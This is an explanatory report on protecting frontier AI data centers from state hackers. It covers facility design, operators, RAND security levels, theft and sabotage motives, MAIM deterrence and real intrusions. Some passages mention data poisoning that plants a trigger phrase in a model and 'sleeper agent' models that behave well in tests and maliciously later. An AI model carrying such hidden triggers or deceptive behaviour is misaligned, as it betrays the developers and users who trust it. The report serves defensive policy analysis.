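# Protecting frontier AI facilities from state hackers, and whether governments should vet and regulate their operators

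## What is a frontier AI facility, and what does protecting it mean?

A frontier AI facility is a data center, or a group of linked ones, that a company uses to train or run the most capable AI models. Most of the largest are in the United States. Rival states may want to steal, corrupt or switch off what these facilities hold, and governments now have to decide how far to trust private firms to keep those states out. Some proposals leave security to the operators, the firms that control a facility or the models in it. Others would have the government vet, license or take over those firms. Judging these proposals requires some knowledge of what the facilities contain, who runs them, and what "secure" would mean.

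### Inside the buildings

The core of a frontier AI facility is a large number of accelerators, chips that perform many of an AI model's calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of such a facility into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, each with very fast memory beside it. Short links connect the chips within a rack, and a high-speed network connects the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. The storage zone holds the training data and the models. Users and outside software connect through the access zone, where a gateway checks requests and routes them to the right servers. Administrators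 configure the whole system from the management zone, which also collects the logs that security staff monitor.

A frontier AI facility also needs heavy power and cooling equipment. A rack of accelerators draws between 30 and 250 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and needs liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts. The control systems that run power, cooling and doors are called operational technology. Guo and Tomlinson leave these systems, the site perimeter, the supply chain and the staff to a separate NIST effort.

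As of late November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, estimated that the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models. The third-largest site is a campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists its IT power as 824 megawatts, its capital cost as $31.2 billion, and its computing power as equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Oracle had confirmed delivery of six of the eight buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI inferred delivery of the other two from the pace of construction. These figures are rough, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power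 capacity, 2026* states that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

These machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, thousands of accelerators share a single job. They run batches of data through the model, work out how to adjust it, and exchange the adjustments over the network before the next batch. Hardware fails daily at this scale, sometimes hourly, so the system keeps saving checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which the job can restart. Each checkpoint is another copy to guard. In inference, servers load a finished model into memory and answer a stream of small requests from many users at once.

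The difference between training and inference matters for security because an operator can in principle train a model on a network with few outside connections, whereas a commercial service has to be reachable from the internet. Operators could take advantage of this by putting the two at separate sites, but they do not always do so. Crusoe (2025), the company that built the Abilene campus, reported that the first buildings there were running both.

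### Who controls a site

Abilene also shows how many firms can be involved in one facility. The real-estate outlet Bisnow reported that Lancium, a data center developer, leases out the land and provides the power infrastructure. Crusoe built the first buildings through a joint venture with two investment firms, and its lawyers at Paul Hastings (2024) described it as their designer, builder and manager. Crusoe leases the completed campus to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *OpenAI*. Oracle owns the chips, so OpenAI, whose models an intruder would most likely be after, owns neither the hardware nor the buildings.

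The exact split of security duties depends on contracts, but the arrangement suggests a rough division. The building's manager is best placed to control doors, guards, power and cooling. The cloud provider looks after the servers, their built-in software and the network. The developer decides which of its own staff can reach a model and through what software. Even if OpenAI did its share perfectly, it would still depend on Crusoe to keep intruders out of the data hall and on Oracle to keep tampered servers out of the racks.

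The ownership of a site can also change. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* records that the next phase at Abilene, first planned for OpenAI and Oracle, went to Microsoft, which adds another operator beside the existing ones. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, the Memphis site's older sister facility, and Anthropic, a competing developer, as its user. A rule that applies to "the operator" of a facility must therefore specify which firm that is.

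### What there is to attack

Model weights have drawn more attention than any other asset. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's layout they make up the model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, made them the subject of *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study that supplied most of the field's vocabulary, partly for economic reasons. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it also took scarce data and expertise. A thief who copies the weights skips all of that and needs only the layout, which may be deducible from the weights, and enough chips to run the model. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. However, a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an illicit copy is easier to notice or block than a stolen document.

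Algorithmic insights have no such protection. These are the methods, code and know-how behind a model, such as a training recipe or a trick for running it more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 study, points out that some of the most valuable insights could leak in an overheard phone call. Insights sit in source code, chat messages, slides and people's heads, so much of the problem lies outside the data center. They are valuable because they speed up progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months.

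A stolen insight is also useful in a different way from a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. They would still have needed their own chips, data and engineers, so a stolen insight may be more useful than a stolen model to a well-equipped state but nearly useless to a small group.

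Training data and user data are targets too. Developers scrape or buy much of their training data, so secrecy matters less for it than for weights, although the cleaned and curated version can be valuable. User data can be sensitive because an inference service handles whatever its customers type or upload, as well as company documents that the software fetches to improve an answer. Operators often log requests and responses for security reasons, and a foreign intelligence service might value those logs even if it had no interest in AI. Finally, an attacker can target the facility's ability to keep running.

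Security specialists sort such harms into three categories. One is confidentiality, which means that only authorized people can see or copy something. Stealing a model violates confidentiality, and no one can recall the copies once they have spread. According to RAND, frontier-grade models have already leaked at least once and arguably twice, from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in a leak reported in January 2024.

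Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the data or the system. An intruder could, for example, plant material in the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and then gives away its developer's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this attack in their catalog. It may not take much material, since research described by Help Net Security found that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant however large the training set is. An altered model could do more damage than a stolen one, because its owner still trusts it.

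Availability means that the system works when people need it. Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Customers in the region lost service. These were physical attacks on cloud sites, but a hacker who reached the cooling or power controls of an AI facility could also take it offline, and would leave less evidence of who was responsible.

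### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

Calling a facility secure means little without specifying the attacker. In 2024, RAND defined five classes of attackers by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attackers in the class with the same number. The classes describe the effort behind a single operation, so attacks by the same government can fall into different classes.

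| Attacker class | Resources behind one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: the system can likely stop amateurs. |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: the system can likely stop most professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort. |
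| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3: the system can likely stop organized criminals and disloyal staff. |
| OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists in hacking, espionage and physical entry, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as wiretapping | SL4: the system can likely stop most routine state operations. |
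| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: one could plausibly claim that the system stops most operations of this kind. |

RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate, even though an insider has far less money and far more access. OC4 and OC5 operations differ partly in frequency. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The security levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system includes everything that SL1 to SL3 require.

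The levels cover only the theft of weights. RAND left out integrity and availability, and at SL5 it would even have operators accept an outage rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix it. An SL rating is therefore not evidence that a site could survive sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights) and added a separate scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2. SL without a prefix still refers to the weight levels.

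RAND's security levels are informed benchmarks, but nobody has measured how often a system at a given level keeps out the attackers it is meant to stop. RAND built the scale from published material and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts rated how feasible each of 38 routes of attack was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned countermeasures to the levels and revised the lists in response to further comments. For most of the routes, it could cite real attacks on other kinds of system, but it did not test the levels by building facilities to each one and seeing who could break in. RAND itself called the results "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A compliance regime is a set of requirements, with a body that sets and checks them and penalties for breaking them.

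The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed on details at SL3, and were far apart on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The benchmarks are therefore weakest at the levels most relevant to state hackers. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

Even if a benchmark is sound, a security level that "likely" stops one operation may not hold for long against a state that can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a system defeats 95 percent of attempts and faces 20 independent attempts in a year. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

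The attacker classes may also shift. RAND defined them by people, time and money, at 2024 levels of skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. If he is right, a $10,000 operation will eventually achieve what once took a much larger budget, and a facility built to stop OC2 will face attacks that its designers had classed as OC3.

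## Why would a rival state target these facilities?

RAND estimates that even the top cyber powers can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year. They could also spend that effort on weapons programs, foreign ministries and telephone networks, so the danger to a frontier AI facility depends on what a state would gain by getting in. The argument that it would gain a great deal is that a few sites hold most of the capability, a thief would save the cost of training, and unreleased models are worth more than public ones. Sabotage could also slow a competitor, and an intruder could keep peacetime access for use in a crisis. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and a defense against one danger may do little about another.

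### Few sites, many copies

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argue that the new AI campuses concentrate enormous economic and military value in a handful of large, expensive sites that can't be moved. An attacker could also hit the local power, water and data lines instead of the campus itself, and an attack on one campus harms every organization that relies on it. They are right about computing power, because an attacker who stopped a campus like Abilene could stop an entire training run.

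The concentration of equipment at a few large campuses matters much less for theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the model. A company that sells access to a model loads the weights onto servers wherever it has capacity, and a thief can look for the least guarded server. The methods behind the model are on laptops and in people's heads. A government that guarded only the largest campuses would therefore protect the equipment better than the models.

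A developer may be able to recover a training run that an attack has stopped. If it keeps its checkpoints at another site, it loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the use of the attacked facility. The harm depends on whether it can find enough chips elsewhere.

### What a theft would save

Stealing a model does not always save money. RAND's upper budget for an OC5 operation is $1 billion, about 13 times the $78 million reported for training GPT-4. At that price, a state that cared only about cost would do better to train its own model. An OC4 operation, at up to $10 million, would cost far less than training. Both comparisons use a training cost from 2023, and newer models have probably cost much more.

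A shortage of chips may be a stronger reason to steal a model than a shortage of money. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese developer may have the money for a large training run but not the hardware. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an undated opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, points out that stealing a model would get around this restriction, because the model would already have been trained on American chips.

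A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it, and with few chips it could run few copies. Serving a whole country takes data centers full of accelerators, but a hacking unit needs far less. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that length cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. At that rate, $1 million would pay for about 11,800 runs. A thief's own costs would differ, but a shortage of chips would probably not stop a spy agency from making good use of a stolen model.

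Distillation can also make a stolen model cheaper to run. In this technique, a developer trains one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to transfer reasoning abilities from its R1 model to smaller ones, and The Cipher Brief's contributors expect that Chinese firms would do the same with a stolen American model.

But distillation is also a substitute for theft, because anyone who can query a public model can collect its answers and train on them. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on outputs from OpenAI's ChatGPT, though it offers no proof. A copy made this way is imperfect, and the provider may notice the heavy querying and cut it off. Someone who holds the weights can generate as many outputs as their chips allow, without a provider monitoring them. Distillation through a public service also doesn't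 work on models that outsiders can't query.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model loses value as other models catch up with it, especially open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took that day's best open model and found the last date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the closed model it is catching. The average gap in score was 8 points. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, scored 151.6, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released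 three days later, scored 158.2.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a stolen model would keep a thief ahead of what anyone can download. Suppose an open model matches a closed one four months after the closed one's release, and a thief needs one month to get the stolen copy running. A thief who copies the model on release day then has an edge for 4 − 1 = 3 months. A thief who takes it three months before release has an edge for 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months.

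| Time of the theft | Edge with a four-month lag | Edge with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after release | 1 month | 3 months |
| On release day | 3 months | 5 months |
| Three months before release | 6 months | 8 months |

The entries are calculated from assumed theft dates and an assumed setup time. Four months is an average over a short period, so an individual model's lead may be longer or shorter. In this calculation, each month of secrecy before release adds a month to the thief's advantage. If the developer never releases the model, the advantage lasts until others reach the same level on their own and an open model follows.

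This supports the view that unreleased models are the greater prize. The Cipher Brief piece makes that argument about internal models, both future products still in testing and specialized systems for AI research. Its figures for China's lag predate the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and are out of date. However, Epoch AI confirms the argument's premise that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. An unreleased model may also be harder to steal, because fewer people know it exists, fewer servers hold it, and customers do not need access to it.

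Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the gap, partly because of these unreleased models and partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly and, as of October 2026, six to seven months for hacking. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It cautions that this result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

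China may gain less than the table suggests, because many of the best open models are Chinese and their developers may have better ones in house. The comparison with downloadable models better fits a state without a leading AI industry, such as Iran or North Korea. Such a state can already do a lot without stealing a model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

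The value of a stolen model that stays ahead for only a few months depends on how the thief uses it. A hacking agency could immediately use a better model to break into networks, and it would keep that access after the model was no longer ahead. An AI developer could use a stolen research model to speed up work on its own next model. An intruder who stays inside the victim's network can also take each new model as it appears, so obsolescence reduces the value of a single theft more than that of permanent access.

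### Sabotage and access held in reserve

A saboteur could quietly corrupt a model or stop the machines that train and run it. As an example of corruption, The Cipher Brief piece cites research on "sleeper agent" models, which behave harmlessly in tests and maliciously later. The piece warns that China could use such techniques against AI systems meant for American infrastructure or defense. The research does not show that an intruder has planted such behavior in a frontier company's training run.

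A rival state might try to disable the machines in these facilities because they would be hard to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development is vulnerable to sabotage because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They do not estimate how long a particular attack would delay its victim.

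Delaying one company may not help the attacker much. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about two points of each other, while the best open model was roughly seven points behind GPT-5.5. A saboteur who stopped OpenAI for four months would have left Google and Anthropic free to continue. To slow the United States as a whole, a rival would have to disable several developers at about the same time, or hit something they all depend on, such as the chip supply.

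There is less evidence that states would break in early and wait. Hendrycks and Khoja say that preparing disruptions against rivals' technology is part of a cyber command's ordinary mandate, even when the stakes are low. That is plausible, but they cite no case from an AI facility. Such access would become more valuable as banks, hospitals and armed forces came to rely on AI services, because an outage during a crisis would then do more harm. It is also hard to keep, because operators patch software and replace hardware, and an intruder risks discovery each time they have to regain access. An attacker could use a foothold in the management zone for theft today and for sabotage later, and defenders may not be able to tell from the intrusion which one the attacker has in mind.

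### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival state might target these facilities to stop another country from gaining sole control of superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a state with such control might develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, possibly including their nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not count on its restraint, so they would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the means as cyberattacks on foreign AI data centers or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure behind them. Some strategists hope this threat could keep the peace, since no great power should expect to win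 a race to superintelligence if the others can all sabotage its project.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, under which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would act preemptively when it saw a dangerous AI project, rather than in response to an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making this less volatile by having states agree on an escalation ladder, which runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes as a last resort. States would also discuss which activities would trigger sabotage and, eventually, let each other verify what their data centers were doing.

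Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, question whether one state could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply that a small lead could grow very fast once AI systems did AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. Nobody has yet observed this, so both sides are guessing about whether a small lead could become decisive, and the need for MAIM depends on the answer.

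Critics also doubt that states would know when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a related assumption, that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and at which an intervention would still prevent superintelligence. David Abecassis fears that a recursion could run its course within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, that a recursion is itself a usable red line, and that vague red lines can work. They note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down its power grid.

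Their reply to Jason Ross Arnold is less convincing. He objects that states can see little of each other's AI work, and they respond that this would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on states seeing enough to choose the right target at the right time. Verification would help states do that, but the authors hope deterrence will bring it about later.

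Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of a MAIM attack adds little reason for a state to give up its program, because it would lose the program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but argue that the threat would still push it toward less risky methods and make it divert resources from research to defense.

The most important disagreement for facility security is over defending AI projects against sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival hardened its project while refusing to negotiate, they would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. On this view, a facility that no foreign service could disrupt would be destabilizing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this point as an objection to MAIM. If AI projects became very resistant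 to hacking and other sabotage, states relying on MAIM could threaten only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

An operator could try to prevent theft while remaining open to sabotage. Strict limits on who can copy the weights, for example, don't protect the power supply. But many measures help prevent both, since a training network cut off from the internet is harder to steal from and to disrupt. An operator also can't leave a weakness that only a cautious superpower could use, because criminals and smaller states would look for it too. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warns that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, which is a strong reason to guard the weights. MAIM is therefore a weak argument for leaving facilities poorly protected and a better one for expecting attacks. If it describes the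 incentives correctly, states will prepare to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not this deters anyone.

### The 2026 strikes in the Gulf

The clearest case of a state attacking data centers is Iran's drone attack of March 1, 2026, on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The United States and Israel had begun a military campaign against Iran on February 28, and Iran attacked the data centers as part of its retaliation against Gulf states that host American forces. According to Tuoi Tre News, which carried a Reuters report, military action had never before disrupted a major American technology company's data center.

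AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Cloud companies plan for the loss of a building. AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers placed far enough apart that one accident should not disable two zones. Other data centers in the same zone can normally take over from one that fails, but a zone that loses several may not have enough capacity left, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (2026). But in the Emirates, the drones took two of the region's three zones offline for more than 24 hours and disrupted banks, payment processors and ride-hailing services across the Gulf, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). More than six months later, AWS still listed its services in the region as disrupted.

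The war soon reached other data centers. According to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a strike on March 11 hit a Tehran data center that held salary data for Iran's armed forces, interrupting their pay. That same day, an outlet affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology sites to attack, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia facilities. Iran also claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Dubai's authorities denied it, and Thubron's *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* mentions only reports that debris from an intercepted drone slightly damaged the front of a building Oracle uses.

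On April 3, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened a frontier AI facility by name. In a video, it showed Stargate UAE, a site under construction near Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, and promised "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. The Next Web reported on April 6 that Iran had not carried out the threat. The site's first 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, were due to open by the end of the year.

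The threat of Iranian attacks appears to have changed the plans for Stargate UAE, the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus. In September, sources told Reuters that the Emirates would probably spread the project across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground buildings, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* also lists electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned.

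These events show that a state at war will attack commercial data centers, and will threaten an AI site in particular, because of the disruption it can cause. They reveal little about hacking, because the AWS sites were ordinary cloud facilities, no one has reported that Iran stole anything from them, and a drone strike does not test an operator's passwords, software or staff. Drone strikes and hacking also require different defenses, since guards and fences would not have stopped the drones and concrete does not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen account. Spreading a campus over many sites to survive missiles may even make hacking easier by giving hackers more buildings, employees and network links to try.

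Drones also need to be within range, and whoever sends them must usually accept open conflict. Vogt and Kollars expect data centers inside the United States and China to be safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A rival that wanted to disable an American facility without starting a war would have a much stronger reason to hack it, because it could do so from home and deny responsibility.

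## What have state hackers done so far?

In recent years, Chinese state hackers have stayed inside American infrastructure networks for years at a time, entered the systems where telephone companies keep wiretap requests, and read a US cabinet secretary's email. None of these targets was a frontier AI facility, but they depended on the same kinds of routers, login systems and building controls that such facilities use, and private companies ran most of the targets. Much less is publicly known about state hacking of AI companies, partly because the public record depends on what those companies choose to disclose.

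### Volt Typhoon

On February 7, 2024, CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from four allied countries warned about a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon. Their advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (CISA, 2024), confirms that the group broke into the networks of multiple organizations, mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

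The hackers typically got in through flaws in equipment that faces the internet, such as firewalls, and then stole administrators' passwords. After that they rarely needed malware, because they logged in as real employees and used the administrative tools already on the machines. This practice, called living off the land, makes an intruder hard to tell apart from the staff. At one organization they probably copied the network's password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept their stolen passwords up to date.

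The hackers did little else once they were in, so the American agencies concluded with high confidence that they were not ordinary spies. The agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war with the United States. In one confirmed case, it had reached a control system and could have moved to another. The agencies warned that such access could let the group manipulate server-room cooling or disrupt energy and water controls.

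The agencies inferred this purpose from the hackers' targets and behavior, and did not report that Volt Typhoon had shut anything down. Still, the case makes it more plausible that a state would break into an AI facility and wait. The state could instead wait inside the local power or water company.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese campaign, aimed to collect information. Its hackers broke into telephone and internet companies, and several American providers lost control of their "lawful intercept" systems, according to Defense One (2025). These systems hold the authorities' requests to wiretap suspected criminals and spies, so a foreign service that reads these requests may learn which of its agents are under surveillance.

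The campaign has been active since at least 2019, according to an FBI official's statement in The Washington Times (2025), but the telephone breaches became public only in 2024. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign* (2025) reported that it targeted more than 200 American companies and reached some 80 countries. The hackers altered routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, to keep their access for long periods. They then used trusted connections to move between networks, according to the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory with other agencies. Some of the flaws they used dated back to 2018, and many telecom companies had never installed the patches.

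From March to December 2024, the hackers were inside a US state's Army National Guard network. They stole administrators' passwords and network diagrams, which the US government feared would help them break into other units' networks, according to ITPro's *‘All US forces must now assume their networks are compromised’*.

The NSA and its partners linked the activity to three named Chinese companies that supply cyber services to China's army and Ministry of State Security. They also said it only partly overlaps with what security firms call Salt Typhoon. The total may therefore include victims of several teams or contractors, so it should not be attributed to one operation.

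There is some evidence that the campaign reached the data center industry. CISA believed that the hackers may have compromised Digital Realty, a large owner of data centers, according to one anonymous source in Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025). Even if the source is correct, a breach of Digital Realty's network would not prove that the hackers reached its tenants' servers.

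### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, hackers began reading email hosted by Microsoft, including that of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. They had a Microsoft signing key, so they did not need anyone's password.

When someone logs in to an online service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that other servers accept as proof of who the user is. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the servers check the signature, so anyone who has the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. It should not have worked on company or government accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software allowed it to. With the key and the flaw together, the hackers could open essentially any account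 on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the best account of what happened. The board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. It found that the hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, kept access to some of them for at least six weeks, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They may have had access for longer, because Microsoft estimated the start date from logs that it normally kept for 30 days.

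The State Department discovered the intrusion on June 15, 2023. Its security team had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license.

The board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key, because Microsoft did not know, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 the company said that the key had probably been in a file saved when a system crashed, but it then found no evidence of such a file. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft also believes, though it gave the board no specific evidence, that the theft was connected to an earlier intrusion by the same group, which had been in its corporate network between April and August 2021. The group had got in through the device of an engineer from a company Microsoft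 had bought. If the two intrusions are connected, the hackers may have held the key for nearly two years before anyone saw them use it.

The board attributed the operation to Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group that several sources tie to the Chinese government. Google linked the group to Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The board concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked. It also pointed to an incident disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers from a different state reached Microsoft's source code and internal systems.

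The case is highly relevant to AI developers that rent their computing from a cloud provider. The State Department could monitor its own mailboxes, but it could not inspect the system that controlled access to them. OpenAI depends on Oracle at Abilene in a similar way. The comparison is limited because the case involved email rather than model weights, and the stolen key did not open every system that Microsoft runs.

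### Break-ins at AI companies

OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and decided not to notify the authorities. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, OpenAI had judged that the hacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, reporting that the hacker had taken details from employees' discussions on an internal forum but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

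OpenAI's judgment may have been correct, but a company is poorly placed to rule out a foreign government's involvement on its own. State hackers can work through contractors and rented servers, and the evidence that links them to a government often comes from intelligence agencies or other victims. Because OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about the incident, they couldn't check its conclusion. An internal forum is also a likely place for algorithmic insights to leak, so the company could have lost something valuable even if the weights were safe.

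More is known about the Google case, because it went to trial. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. They would have been most useful to someone who wanted to build a frontier AI facility. The charges did not concern a model's weights.

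Ding was meanwhile in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used his badge several times to make it look as if he were at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, he could still download the files to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later.

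In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, as the charge requires. The theft convictions stand, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

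On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

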